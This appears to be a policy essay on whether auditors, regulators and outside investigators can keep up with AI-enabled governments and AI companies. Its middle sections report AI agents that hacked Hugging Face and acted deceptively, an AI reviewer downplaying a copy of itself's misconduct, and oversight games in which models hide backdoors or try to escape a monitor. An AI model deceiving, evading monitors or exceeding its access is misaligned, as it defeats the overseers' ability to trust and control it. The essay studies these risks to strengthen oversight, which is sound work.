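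## Whether overseers' capacity keeps up with what they must watch

An audit office with a good AI model can read far more than its staff could alone. But the ministry it audits can also use AI to make more decisions. Overseers will see a growing share of what a centre does only if their capacity to review grows faster than the centre's capacity to act.

An overseer's coverage is the share of the centre's decisions that it can review. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 permit decisions a year and its auditors can review 1,000 of them, so coverage is 10%. If AI multiplies the number of decisions the auditors can review by 20 and the number the agency makes by 100, the auditors can review 20,000 out of a million, and coverage falls to 2%. If the multipliers are swapped, they can review 100,000 out of 200,000, and coverage rises to 50%.

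Oversight keeps up only if AI increases overseers' capacity at least as much as it increases the activity they must watch, and this probably varies a lot between kinds of work. AI won't let a transport ministry build a hundred times as many roads, because money and land limit road building far more than a shortage of clerks does. A model that reads invoices should therefore let overseers check a larger share of road contracts. Software that sets prices or scores applicants has no such limit, and may make millions of decisions where an office of people made thousands.

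### What a small sample can catch

If an overseer reviews a random share c of all decisions and recognises every abuse it sees, its chance of finding at least one of n abuses is about 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. At 2% coverage, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of catching an official who repeats the same abuse 100 times, but only a 2% chance of catching one who commits a single decisive abuse.

| Coverage | One act | 10 repeated abuses | 100 repeated abuses |
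|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

For estimating the rate of routine errors, the number of decisions auditors check matters more than the share they check. If 5% of the agency's permit decisions are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 out of 10,000 will usually put the error rate within about 1.3 percentage points of the truth. A sample of 20,000 out of a million will usually put it within 0.3 points. So the auditors whose coverage fell from 10% to 2% would know more precisely than before how often the agency makes routine errors.

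They would be much worse at catching a single act. With the earlier illustrative figures (a penalty of 100, a gain of 6 and a q of 0.8), reducing coverage from 10% to 2% lowers the expected penalty for one hidden act from 8 to 1.6, which is less than the gain, so the act becomes worthwhile.

An overseer can avoid this problem by reviewing every decision above a certain size, as long as the decisions that matter most look big, as a merger approval does. Such a review could miss a one-line change to the instructions of a system that will make the next million decisions, and it would miss a large contract that a ministry has split into small ones.

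If the official gains 6 from each of the hundred abuses, the total gain is 600, so a penalty of 100 for the one abuse that auditors find is too small to deter it. The auditors have to use the first case to find the others. AI should be good at this, since a model given one example of abuse can search all million decisions for similar ones.

The 87% figure also depends on reviewers recognising every abuse they see. If they recognise only 40%, like the model in the earlier contracts example, the chance of finding at least one of the hundred falls to about 55%. Wider coverage therefore helps less when the reviewer is less reliable.

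### Choosing whom to audit in Brazil

Overseers can also choose whom to audit better than a random draw would. Brazil has used a lottery to select municipalities for audit. Avis and colleagues used these audits to estimate how much a past audit reduces corruption, and the lottery makes it possible to compare random selection with selection by machine learning.

Each round of the lottery picks 50 to 60 of the country's 5,570 municipalities, or about 1%, according to *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025). Municipalities with more than 500,000 people are not in the draw, so the lottery never covers the mayors of the largest cities.

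Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, estimate that a model could find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits. An earlier version of the paper (2021) gives the design in detail. They trained a classifier that combines many decision trees to predict where auditors would find serious corruption, using 797 items from municipal budgets and the findings of audits in 1,481 municipalities, and then tested it on cases it had not seen.

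The classifier was right 72% of the time. Auditors had found serious corruption in about 42% of cases, so calling every municipality clean would have been right about 58% of the time. Given one corrupt and one clean municipality, the classifier ranked the corrupt one as riskier 77% of the time. That is good enough to decide where to send auditors, though far from enough to prove guilt.

In the simulations, auditing the municipalities that the classifier ranked as riskiest found 84% more corrupt ones than auditing by lottery. The audit agency could also have found as many as the lottery did with 45% fewer audits. The gain could not have been much larger, because about two in five of the lottery's audits already found a corrupt municipality. Where misconduct is rarer, good targeting could in principle multiply detections many times over, but there would be fewer known cases to train a model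 on.

Targeting raised a corrupt municipality's chance of an audit in any one year from 3.6% to 6.7%. On the same illustrative figures as before, and if audits always find the misconduct, the expected penalty would rise from about 2.9 to 5.4, still less than the gain of 6. Auditing past years may matter more than targeting. A team of 10 to 15 usually spends a couple of weeks in a municipality and checks a random list of federal transfers from the previous three or four years. If misconduct stays open to audit for four years, even the lottery has a 14% chance of reaching it (1 − 0.964⁴), and the expected penalty rises to about 11. So a rule that makes a centre keep its records for longer can raise coverage without more auditors, and better AI makes those old records more likely to expose misconduct by whoever wrote them.

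Ash and colleagues found that their budget-based measure of corruption fell after audits that uncovered corruption, by about 18 percentage points, or roughly half its previous level. It did not change after audits that uncovered none. Targeting audits where they are likely to find corruption should therefore also do more to change behaviour.

These are simulations with past data, and no mayor in them knew about the classifier. Mayors who learned which budget items looked suspicious could record that spending under other headings. An agency that relied on the classifier would probably need to keep some random audits, both to notice such changes and to keep mayors of low-risk municipalities from feeling safe.

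A lottery also has the advantage that a government cannot easily use it to harass its opponents. Ash and colleagues found that their targeting would have audited some parties' mayors considerably more often than others'. When they adjusted it to give each party the same audit rate, the gains were similar. But somebody has to make that adjustment, and in Brazil the auditors belong to the federal government. Like most of the evidence on monitoring, this case concerns a central authority overseeing its subordinates.

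### From flagging to investigating

Researchers in Brazil and Ecuador are developing similar tools. In a dissertation for São Paulo's state audit court, Macieira improved a model that helps auditors choose which accounts to examine, using public data on spending, population, schooling and health. In Ecuador, where public procurement came to almost $8 billion in 2024, a university project called Kapak collects procurement data to produce indicators of corruption risk.

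A review by the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre, *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, covers a wider range of such tools. These can flag risky tenders, fake bidders and officials' conflicts of interest, partly because they combine datasets that used to be separate. Centralisation helps directly here, because a fake bidder is easier to spot once the company register and the tender records are in one place.

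U4 finds that AI has been tested far less in investigations than in prevention and detection. It sees promise in using AI to gather evidence and review large sets of documents, based on a handful of real applications. The gap in testing matters for upward oversight because holding a minister or a chief executive responsible usually requires an overseer to reconstruct who knew what and when. A flag on a tender can help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't provide that account.

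The tools also need examples to learn from. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), which describes the Ecuadorian work, says machine learning for detecting corruption remains relatively unexplored, largely because there are few large and reliable sets of labelled cases. Brazil had such a set because its government had paid teams of auditors to visit municipalities for years. Nobody has audited AI companies or presidents in comparable numbers, so a model for detecting their misconduct would have very little to train on.

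### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe unusually frankly what it is like to oversee something too large to read.

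They had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had 180 hours between them, which is not enough to read two transcripts.

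So the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR says an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. A model working at the highest speed OpenAI allowed could read every transcript once in under seven minutes, on the same assumption about length.

Checking then became the bottleneck. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read it all, not counting the time to compare it with the transcripts. The analysis was often hard to understand, and the most important findings were often not highlighted. As in Simon's attention problem, the system still produced more than three people could digest.

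METR gives several reasons to distrust the analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent's analysis did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. A second agent that reviewed the case suggested that the first might have exaggerated how concerning the action was.

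The last of these errors is the most worrying for oversight, because a second AI opinion made the finding worse. A second reviewer adds little if it shares the first one's bias. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so the investigators used it to judge copies of itself. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Sampling also helped them check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and the company added most of the rest after they pointed out how incomplete the set was. They then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, although small parts of many transcripts were missing. An overseer with any independent list of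 what should exist can use this method with little effort, and it is very hard to cheat. If a centre withheld a tenth of its files at random, 100 random checks would have about a 0.003% chance of missing the gap. However, OpenAI also supplied the messages, so the list was not fully independent.

The investigators' capacity also depended on OpenAI. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. METR praises OpenAI's cooperation, but a less willing company could have severely hampered the work without refusing any request, by leaving the rate limit unchanged.

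METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Those errors matter, but for most overseers the alternative is no investigation at all. In a few days, three people got a usable account of events that they could not have read about in years, though they are less sure of it than they would be of a smaller case they had read themselves.

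### Judgements that no record settles

METR's investigators could check a claim against a transcript if they had time. Overseers also have to make judgements that no document can confirm, such as whether a company's AI safety plan addresses the risks that matter. A regulator with fifty such plans to review would like a model to pick out the weak ones.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something close to this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The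 test is to identify which proposal the researcher preferred in each of the 92 remaining pairs.

Other researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, managed 60%, and the rest were statistically hard to tell from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but being very good at other work had evidently not made these models good at this task.

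Some of the failures would matter in an audit office. Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. A company that knew this could write a safety plan that answered every item on the regulator's form but missed the main danger. More computation raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it did not reliably help the other models.

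Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals were sound, and reported that the models were biased towards optimism. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments whose results can be measured. These results fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. AI reviewers can be excellent at finding a payment above the legal limit but poor at judging whether a lawful policy is reckless.

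People are not very good at these judgements either. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussing them and keeping only the judgements held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. A human panel is therefore a better judge than today's models mainly when it has time to argue, and overseers lack time. The researchers spent about an hour discussing each group of five questions. A regulator could do this for the few most important plans but not for every decision a centre makes.

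### Buying the tools and using them late

Capable AI lets overseers check more only if their offices use it. U4's *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* credits AI with successes in procurement, fraud detection and the fight against money laundering, but says it has not overcome scarce resources, poor data or resistance within organisations. It also has not gained the public's trust, partly because it is hard to explain how the systems work. An auditor who cannot explain why a model flagged a contract will have trouble defending the finding in court.

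How much slow adoption matters depends on whether overseers' capacity starts growing late or grows more slowly than the number of decisions they must watch. Suppose an overseer can review 10% of a centre's decisions, and AI then doubles the number of decisions every year. If the overseer's capacity also doubles every year but starts three years late, the share it can review falls to 1.25% and stays there. If its capacity starts growing on time but by only 50% a year, the share falls by a quarter every year, to about 2.4% after five years and 0.6% after ten, and keeps falling.

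A late overseer can catch up by making one large purchase of tools and training, but one whose capacity grows more slowly than the activity it oversees needs a budget that rises with that activity, or a rule that limits how fast the centre can add decisions that nobody outside can review. Legislatures rarely write either into law, and an audit office whose budget depends on the government it audits is in a weak position to ask for them.

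### More complaints than anyone can read

Fire-alarm oversight also has a capacity problem, because writing a complaint with AI takes almost no effort. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 complaints a year, of which 100 are well founded, and its staff read them all. AI then helps people who could never have written a formal complaint, and the number of well-founded complaints doubles to 200. But it helps everyone else too, and the total rises to 20,000. If the staff still read only 1,000, chosen at random, they will find about ten well-founded complaints, down from 100.

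The regulator can use AI to choose which 1,000 complaints its staff read. If the AI picks out half of the well-founded complaints, the staff will find 100, the same number as before AI. It would have to pick out more than half for the regulator to gain anything from the people who can now complain for the first time.

A centre could also flood an overseer on purpose. If a court asked an agency for its reasons, the agency could supply 100,000 fluent pages where it once supplied 200, and still comply fully with the order. Courts already have some defences, such as page limits and penalties for wasting the court's time, which put the burden of length back on whoever files the documents. A regulator could do the same by requiring the centre to name the few documents its decision rests on, checking a random sample of the rest and punishing any important omission heavily.

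## How far the centre's AI is ahead of its overseers' AI

METR's investigators used OpenAI's own model to read OpenAI's transcripts. An overseer who doesn't want to depend on the company under investigation can download an open-weight model instead. But that model will probably be weaker than the ones the company sells, and those may be weaker than the ones it keeps for itself.

Suppose a company starts using a new model in January and sells access to it from April, and another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model in August. A journalist with a subscription is then three months behind the company, and an audit office that uses only open-weight models is seven months behind. The company may let a regulator test the January model in March, but only for a few weeks, and the regulator couldn't use it to read the company's records.

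### Closed and open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the easiest of these gaps to measure, because outsiders can run the same tests on both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2).

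For example, on 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model which scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

These scores are quite uncertain. Epoch's intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 (155.4 to 165.8) overlap, and each is wider than the average gap. An average over several models is more reliable than one comparison, but a general index may still be a poor measure of how well a model does the work an overseer needs, such as spotting a rigged tender. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If AI progress doubled in speed, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 16 points instead of 8.

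The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the gap at a similar four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. The report covers models released up to October 2025 and finds that the gap had narrowed over two years.

Overseers can make up some of the lag with better software. A scaffold is a program built around a model that lets it use tools and break a job into steps. According to the institute, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%. In the past, the newest model with only a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. An audit office with a slightly old model and good software could therefore do better than one with the newest model and little else. But the company can build good scaffolds too, and it employs more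 engineers than an audit office does.

### Internal and public models

Much less is known about the models that companies keep to themselves. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney report that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. They argue that internal models are the first to develop dangerous abilities and increasingly help to build their successors, but that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers.

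Anthropic began using a version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 but did not announce it until April, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the middle of that year. A lead can also outlast a model's release. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most customers would then be able to use Astra, but without all the abilities available to OpenAI.

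A few dates like these cannot establish the typical lead, let alone the largest. Companies choose which internal models to announce, and they have more reason to announce one that succeeds at mathematics than one that helps them lobby. METR's investigators could check OpenAI's transcripts against a list of messages, but nobody outside the companies has a list of internal models to check announcements against. The dates also don't show how much better an internal model is, and Epoch's data list one unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, without a score.

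### What regulators can test and use

Regulators sometimes see a model before the public does. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements from 2024. That brought all five major US developers into voluntary testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agency would evaluate the models and research their capabilities.

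A regulator with early access need not examine systems months late, but it may be far less able to make use of that access. By November the US centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The UK institute had studied more than 30 systems in its first two years and published the main trends, though it acknowledged it may generally underestimate what models can do.

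There is no public figure for this gap comparable to Epoch's four months. To produce one, someone would have to find out which models a regulator's staff have tested, which they use in their daily work, and how well they use them. A regulator with early access to models can still be years behind if it is slow to adopt new tools.

### Who could check Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The US government used export controls to delay Fable's deployment,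 according to *Beware delaying public deployment*.

For at least five weeks, the public did not know that the model existed. From April, the Glasswing organisations, which Anthropic had picked, could try it. Other experts had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners published. Epoch AI reviewed that evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. This partial confirmation is useful because a company about to sell shares has a commercial reason to describe its product as dangerously powerful.

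Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the launch of Fable. If an open-weight equivalent took another four months, an audit office relying on open weights would be more than seven months behind Anthropic's staff. This estimate is rough, since Anthropic had presumably started on a stronger model by then.

### Weaknesses that outsiders could not check

Mythos Preview also produced findings that were much easier to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with the model, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

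*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why the HAWK attack was easy to verify. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only somewhat shortens a very long calculation, and nobody can confirm that by running it to the end. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

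On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption standards for the quantum era, and independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to those standards, citing other discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it privately. The NSA and two other US offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

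On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new standards. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

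| Who could check | Claude Mythos Preview | The December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | From 24 February 2026 | Dates withheld |
| Governments | No date announced | US before 2 December, UK by 3 December |
| Outsiders chosen by the developer | From April | None announced |
| Anyone else | From 9 June, using a similar model with safeguards | Not yet |

Some confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and it did not say how it had checked it. The NSA is also not a neutral judge of what should be secret, because it breaks other countries' codes.

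The secrecy has a good reason, since publishing the method would help attackers before anyone could replace the weak algorithms. But it also prevents anyone else from assessing the reassurance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or merely weaken them. Rumours spread in the absence of these details. By contrast, outsiders could judge how serious Monday's attack was because Anthropic had published it.

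Companies could sometimes prove such a claim without revealing the method. If an attack recovers secret keys, independent cryptographers could generate some test keys and ask the company to recover them. This test wouldn't work for a finding that only makes an attack somewhat easier. It also wouldn't show how long the company had known, which outsiders need to know to judge the size of its lead and how promptly it told the government.

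### How an AI overseer does against a stronger model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how far a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) discuss which player is secretly eliminating them and vote to remove a suspect.
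- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and a Guard judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides faulty behaviour in a short program, and a Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while a Guard monitors it. Another model narrates and decides whether it escaped.

Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with separate ratings for each model as Guard and as Houdini. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

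1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and wins one game in eleven when it is 400 points behind. The paper then compares these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In the paper's theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once further intelligence no longer helps.

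In Debate, Wargames and Mafia, stronger models improved more as Guards (the overseers) than as Houdinis (the models being overseen). They hardly improved as Houdinis in Debate and Wargames, but did in Mafia. Houdinis gained more from intelligence than Guards only in Backdoor Code. Stronger Houdinis won more often there because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding working ones.

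The study also considers oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. Using several stages can still help, because a Guard does better against a Houdini that is only slightly ahead. If the game strongly favours the Houdini, one stage is best.

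Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success with the best number of stages when the final Houdini starts 400 general points ahead of the first Guard. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's answer in about ten of eleven votes.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% (a judge who guesses gets 50%) |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
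| Wargames | 9.4% |

These chances fall further as the gap grows. They come from lines fitted to the results of single games, assuming that the lines continue and the stages are independent. Nobody played out a full chain of stages. The models are also old, and they were only following instructions to misbehave in simplified games.

The table does not estimate a regulator's chance of catching an AI company. A regulator can demand documents, question staff and come back next year, none of which a Guard can do. But a company can often decide what the regulator sees, which a Houdini can't. The games also use a different rating scale from Epoch's, so Epoch's gap of 8 points cannot be converted into a chance of success in them.

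Even a low chance of detection may be enough to deter misconduct. With the earlier illustrative penalty of 100, gain of 6 and q of 0.8, a p of only 0.094 gives an expected penalty of about 7.5, which is more than the gain. But that would not deter executives who believed that after one successful act no one could punish them.

### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators have started to require AI developers to disclose more, but mostly when they release a model. California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main requirement, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, is that before publicly deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, developers publish a report on its catastrophic risks, their evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirements and takes effect at the start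 of 2027.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. To offer such a model in the EU, its developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet these duties, so it too mainly covers models that developers put on the market.

SB 53 does cover internal models in one respect. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, a summary covering Mythos could have arrived as late as 24 May, weeks after Anthropic announced the model publicly. The requirement would matter more for a company that never announced its model, but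 the company writes the summary itself and sends it to a state office instead of the public.

The thresholds also leave gaps. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If so, the company's flagship model of 2025 exceeded the EU's threshold but not California's. A rule based on internal use, or on what a model can do, would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would first have to learn that the model exists.

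### Earlier access for public testers

US policy relies more on early testing than on disclosure. A June 2026 executive order directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The government asks developers to give it access to models above a secret threshold up to 30 days before releasing them to their first "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners either.

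The timing is another weakness. Anthropic had been using Mythos for at least five weeks before the April announcement, so a 30-day window before the partners received it would probably have opened after internal use began. Testers who arrive then can still warn about a release, but they are too late to stop the company from using the model to build its successor.

Early access also informs the public only if the testers can speak freely. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at CAISSI, which is supposed to be independent, to report to that office informally. Such access may narrow the gap between companies and the government but not the gap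 between companies and everyone else. Likewise, the government learned the details of the December cryptography findings, but the public did not.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres sponsored by the Defense Department assess the tests. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they would still depend on the government, which would also keep the final decision. They would therefore be better placed to catch technical errors than to expose an official who was protecting a company.

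Private auditors are another possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

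### Releasing models sooner

A company could also shrink its lead over the public by releasing its models sooner. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety tests before release can backfire if the company keeps using the model internally during the tests. The company may use it to develop stronger models, and these can be shaped by the internal model's own goals or by goals its owners give it. By the time a successor goes on sale, it may be too late for outsiders to intervene. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It suggests that companies publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for their own research.

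The essay is tentative and acknowledges serious drawbacks. More people could misuse a released model. Rival developers could also use it for their own research or train their models on its answers, which would speed up AI development in general. But faster rivals are partly a benefit for anyone worried about one company pulling far ahead.

The cryptographic weaknesses are a hard case for this remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 for their highest-priority systems. If the models that found the weaknesses went on sale immediately, attackers might use them to find the same weaknesses while many organisations were still using the old algorithms.

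Overseers rarely need the abilities that make early release dangerous, however. An audit office checking whether one family owns three bidders, for example, does not need to break any encryption. A developer could therefore release a strong model early and block or restrict its hacking abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable and OpenAI planned to do with Astra. Forcing developers to release the weights would make such limits much harder to keep, because people can retrain a model they have downloaded. A restricted release would give the audit office most of the capability it needs months earlier, but the office would be renting the model from a company that can withdraw it.

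## Whether outsiders can see into governments that pool their data

An overseer with a strong AI model still needs records to read, and governments control most of the records about themselves. Merging databases lets a government watch its own officials, contractors and benefit claimants more closely, but it does not give courts, legislators or journalists the right to search the merged data. That right has to come from separate, enforceable rules.

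### China's pollution monitors

For years, China's central government promoted local officials partly for meeting air quality targets, but it relied on those same officials for the readings and could not easily check them. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (working paper 2020, journal article 2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues measured what happened to the readings when local officials lost control of them.

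Under the old system, local bureaus passed their data to Beijing without validation. They could report a lower number than the monitor showed, or leave out the most polluted hours. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the monitors to a national network that sent it readings in real time, with automatic alerts when neighbouring stations disagreed. The minimum for a daily average also rose from 12 hours of readings to 20. Suppose pollution is 60 for half the day and 140 for the other half, an average of 100. An official could report 60 by choosing the cleanest 12 hours, but no lower than 92 if 20 hours were required.

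The study covers 654 stations in 123 cities, which switched to the new system on different dates. It concentrates on PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, because the equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same. Air does not suddenly get dirtier because a monitor goes online, so a jump in the reported level on that day suggests that officials had been under-reporting. In slightly simplified form, Greenstone and colleagues estimated

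P = β₁A + β₂f(d) + β₃A·f(d) + controls.

P is the reported level, A is 0 before automation and 1 afterwards, β₁ is the jump at the switch, and d is the number of days since the switch. The function f(d) captures any gradual trend, which can differ before and after. The equation also controls for weather, month and station.

The jump in reported pollution came to about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump, so the air had not changed. The stricter rule on missing hours did not explain the result either. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline. Cities that switched earlier might have picked a clean season to hide the change.

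Officials seem to have falsified the numbers that mattered to their careers. PM10 determined a city's pollution score more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the score, rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Of the 74 cities with complete enough data to study individually, 33 showed statistically significant under-reporting, and under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

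This is strong evidence that direct access to data helps a central government check its subordinates, although the technology was mostly sensors and simple comparisons, little of which would count as AI today. The study does not test whether Beijing punished the officials it caught, or whether anyone could have caught Beijing altering the national figures.

The public did gain hourly readings from more than 1,600 stations, and online searches for face masks tripled after automation. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase in searches came from better data and how much from the publicity about pollution at the time. Upward oversight also helped start the reform. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting its own hourly readings, which the Chinese government could not edit. They were typically higher than the official ones, and people started to doubt the government's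 numbers.

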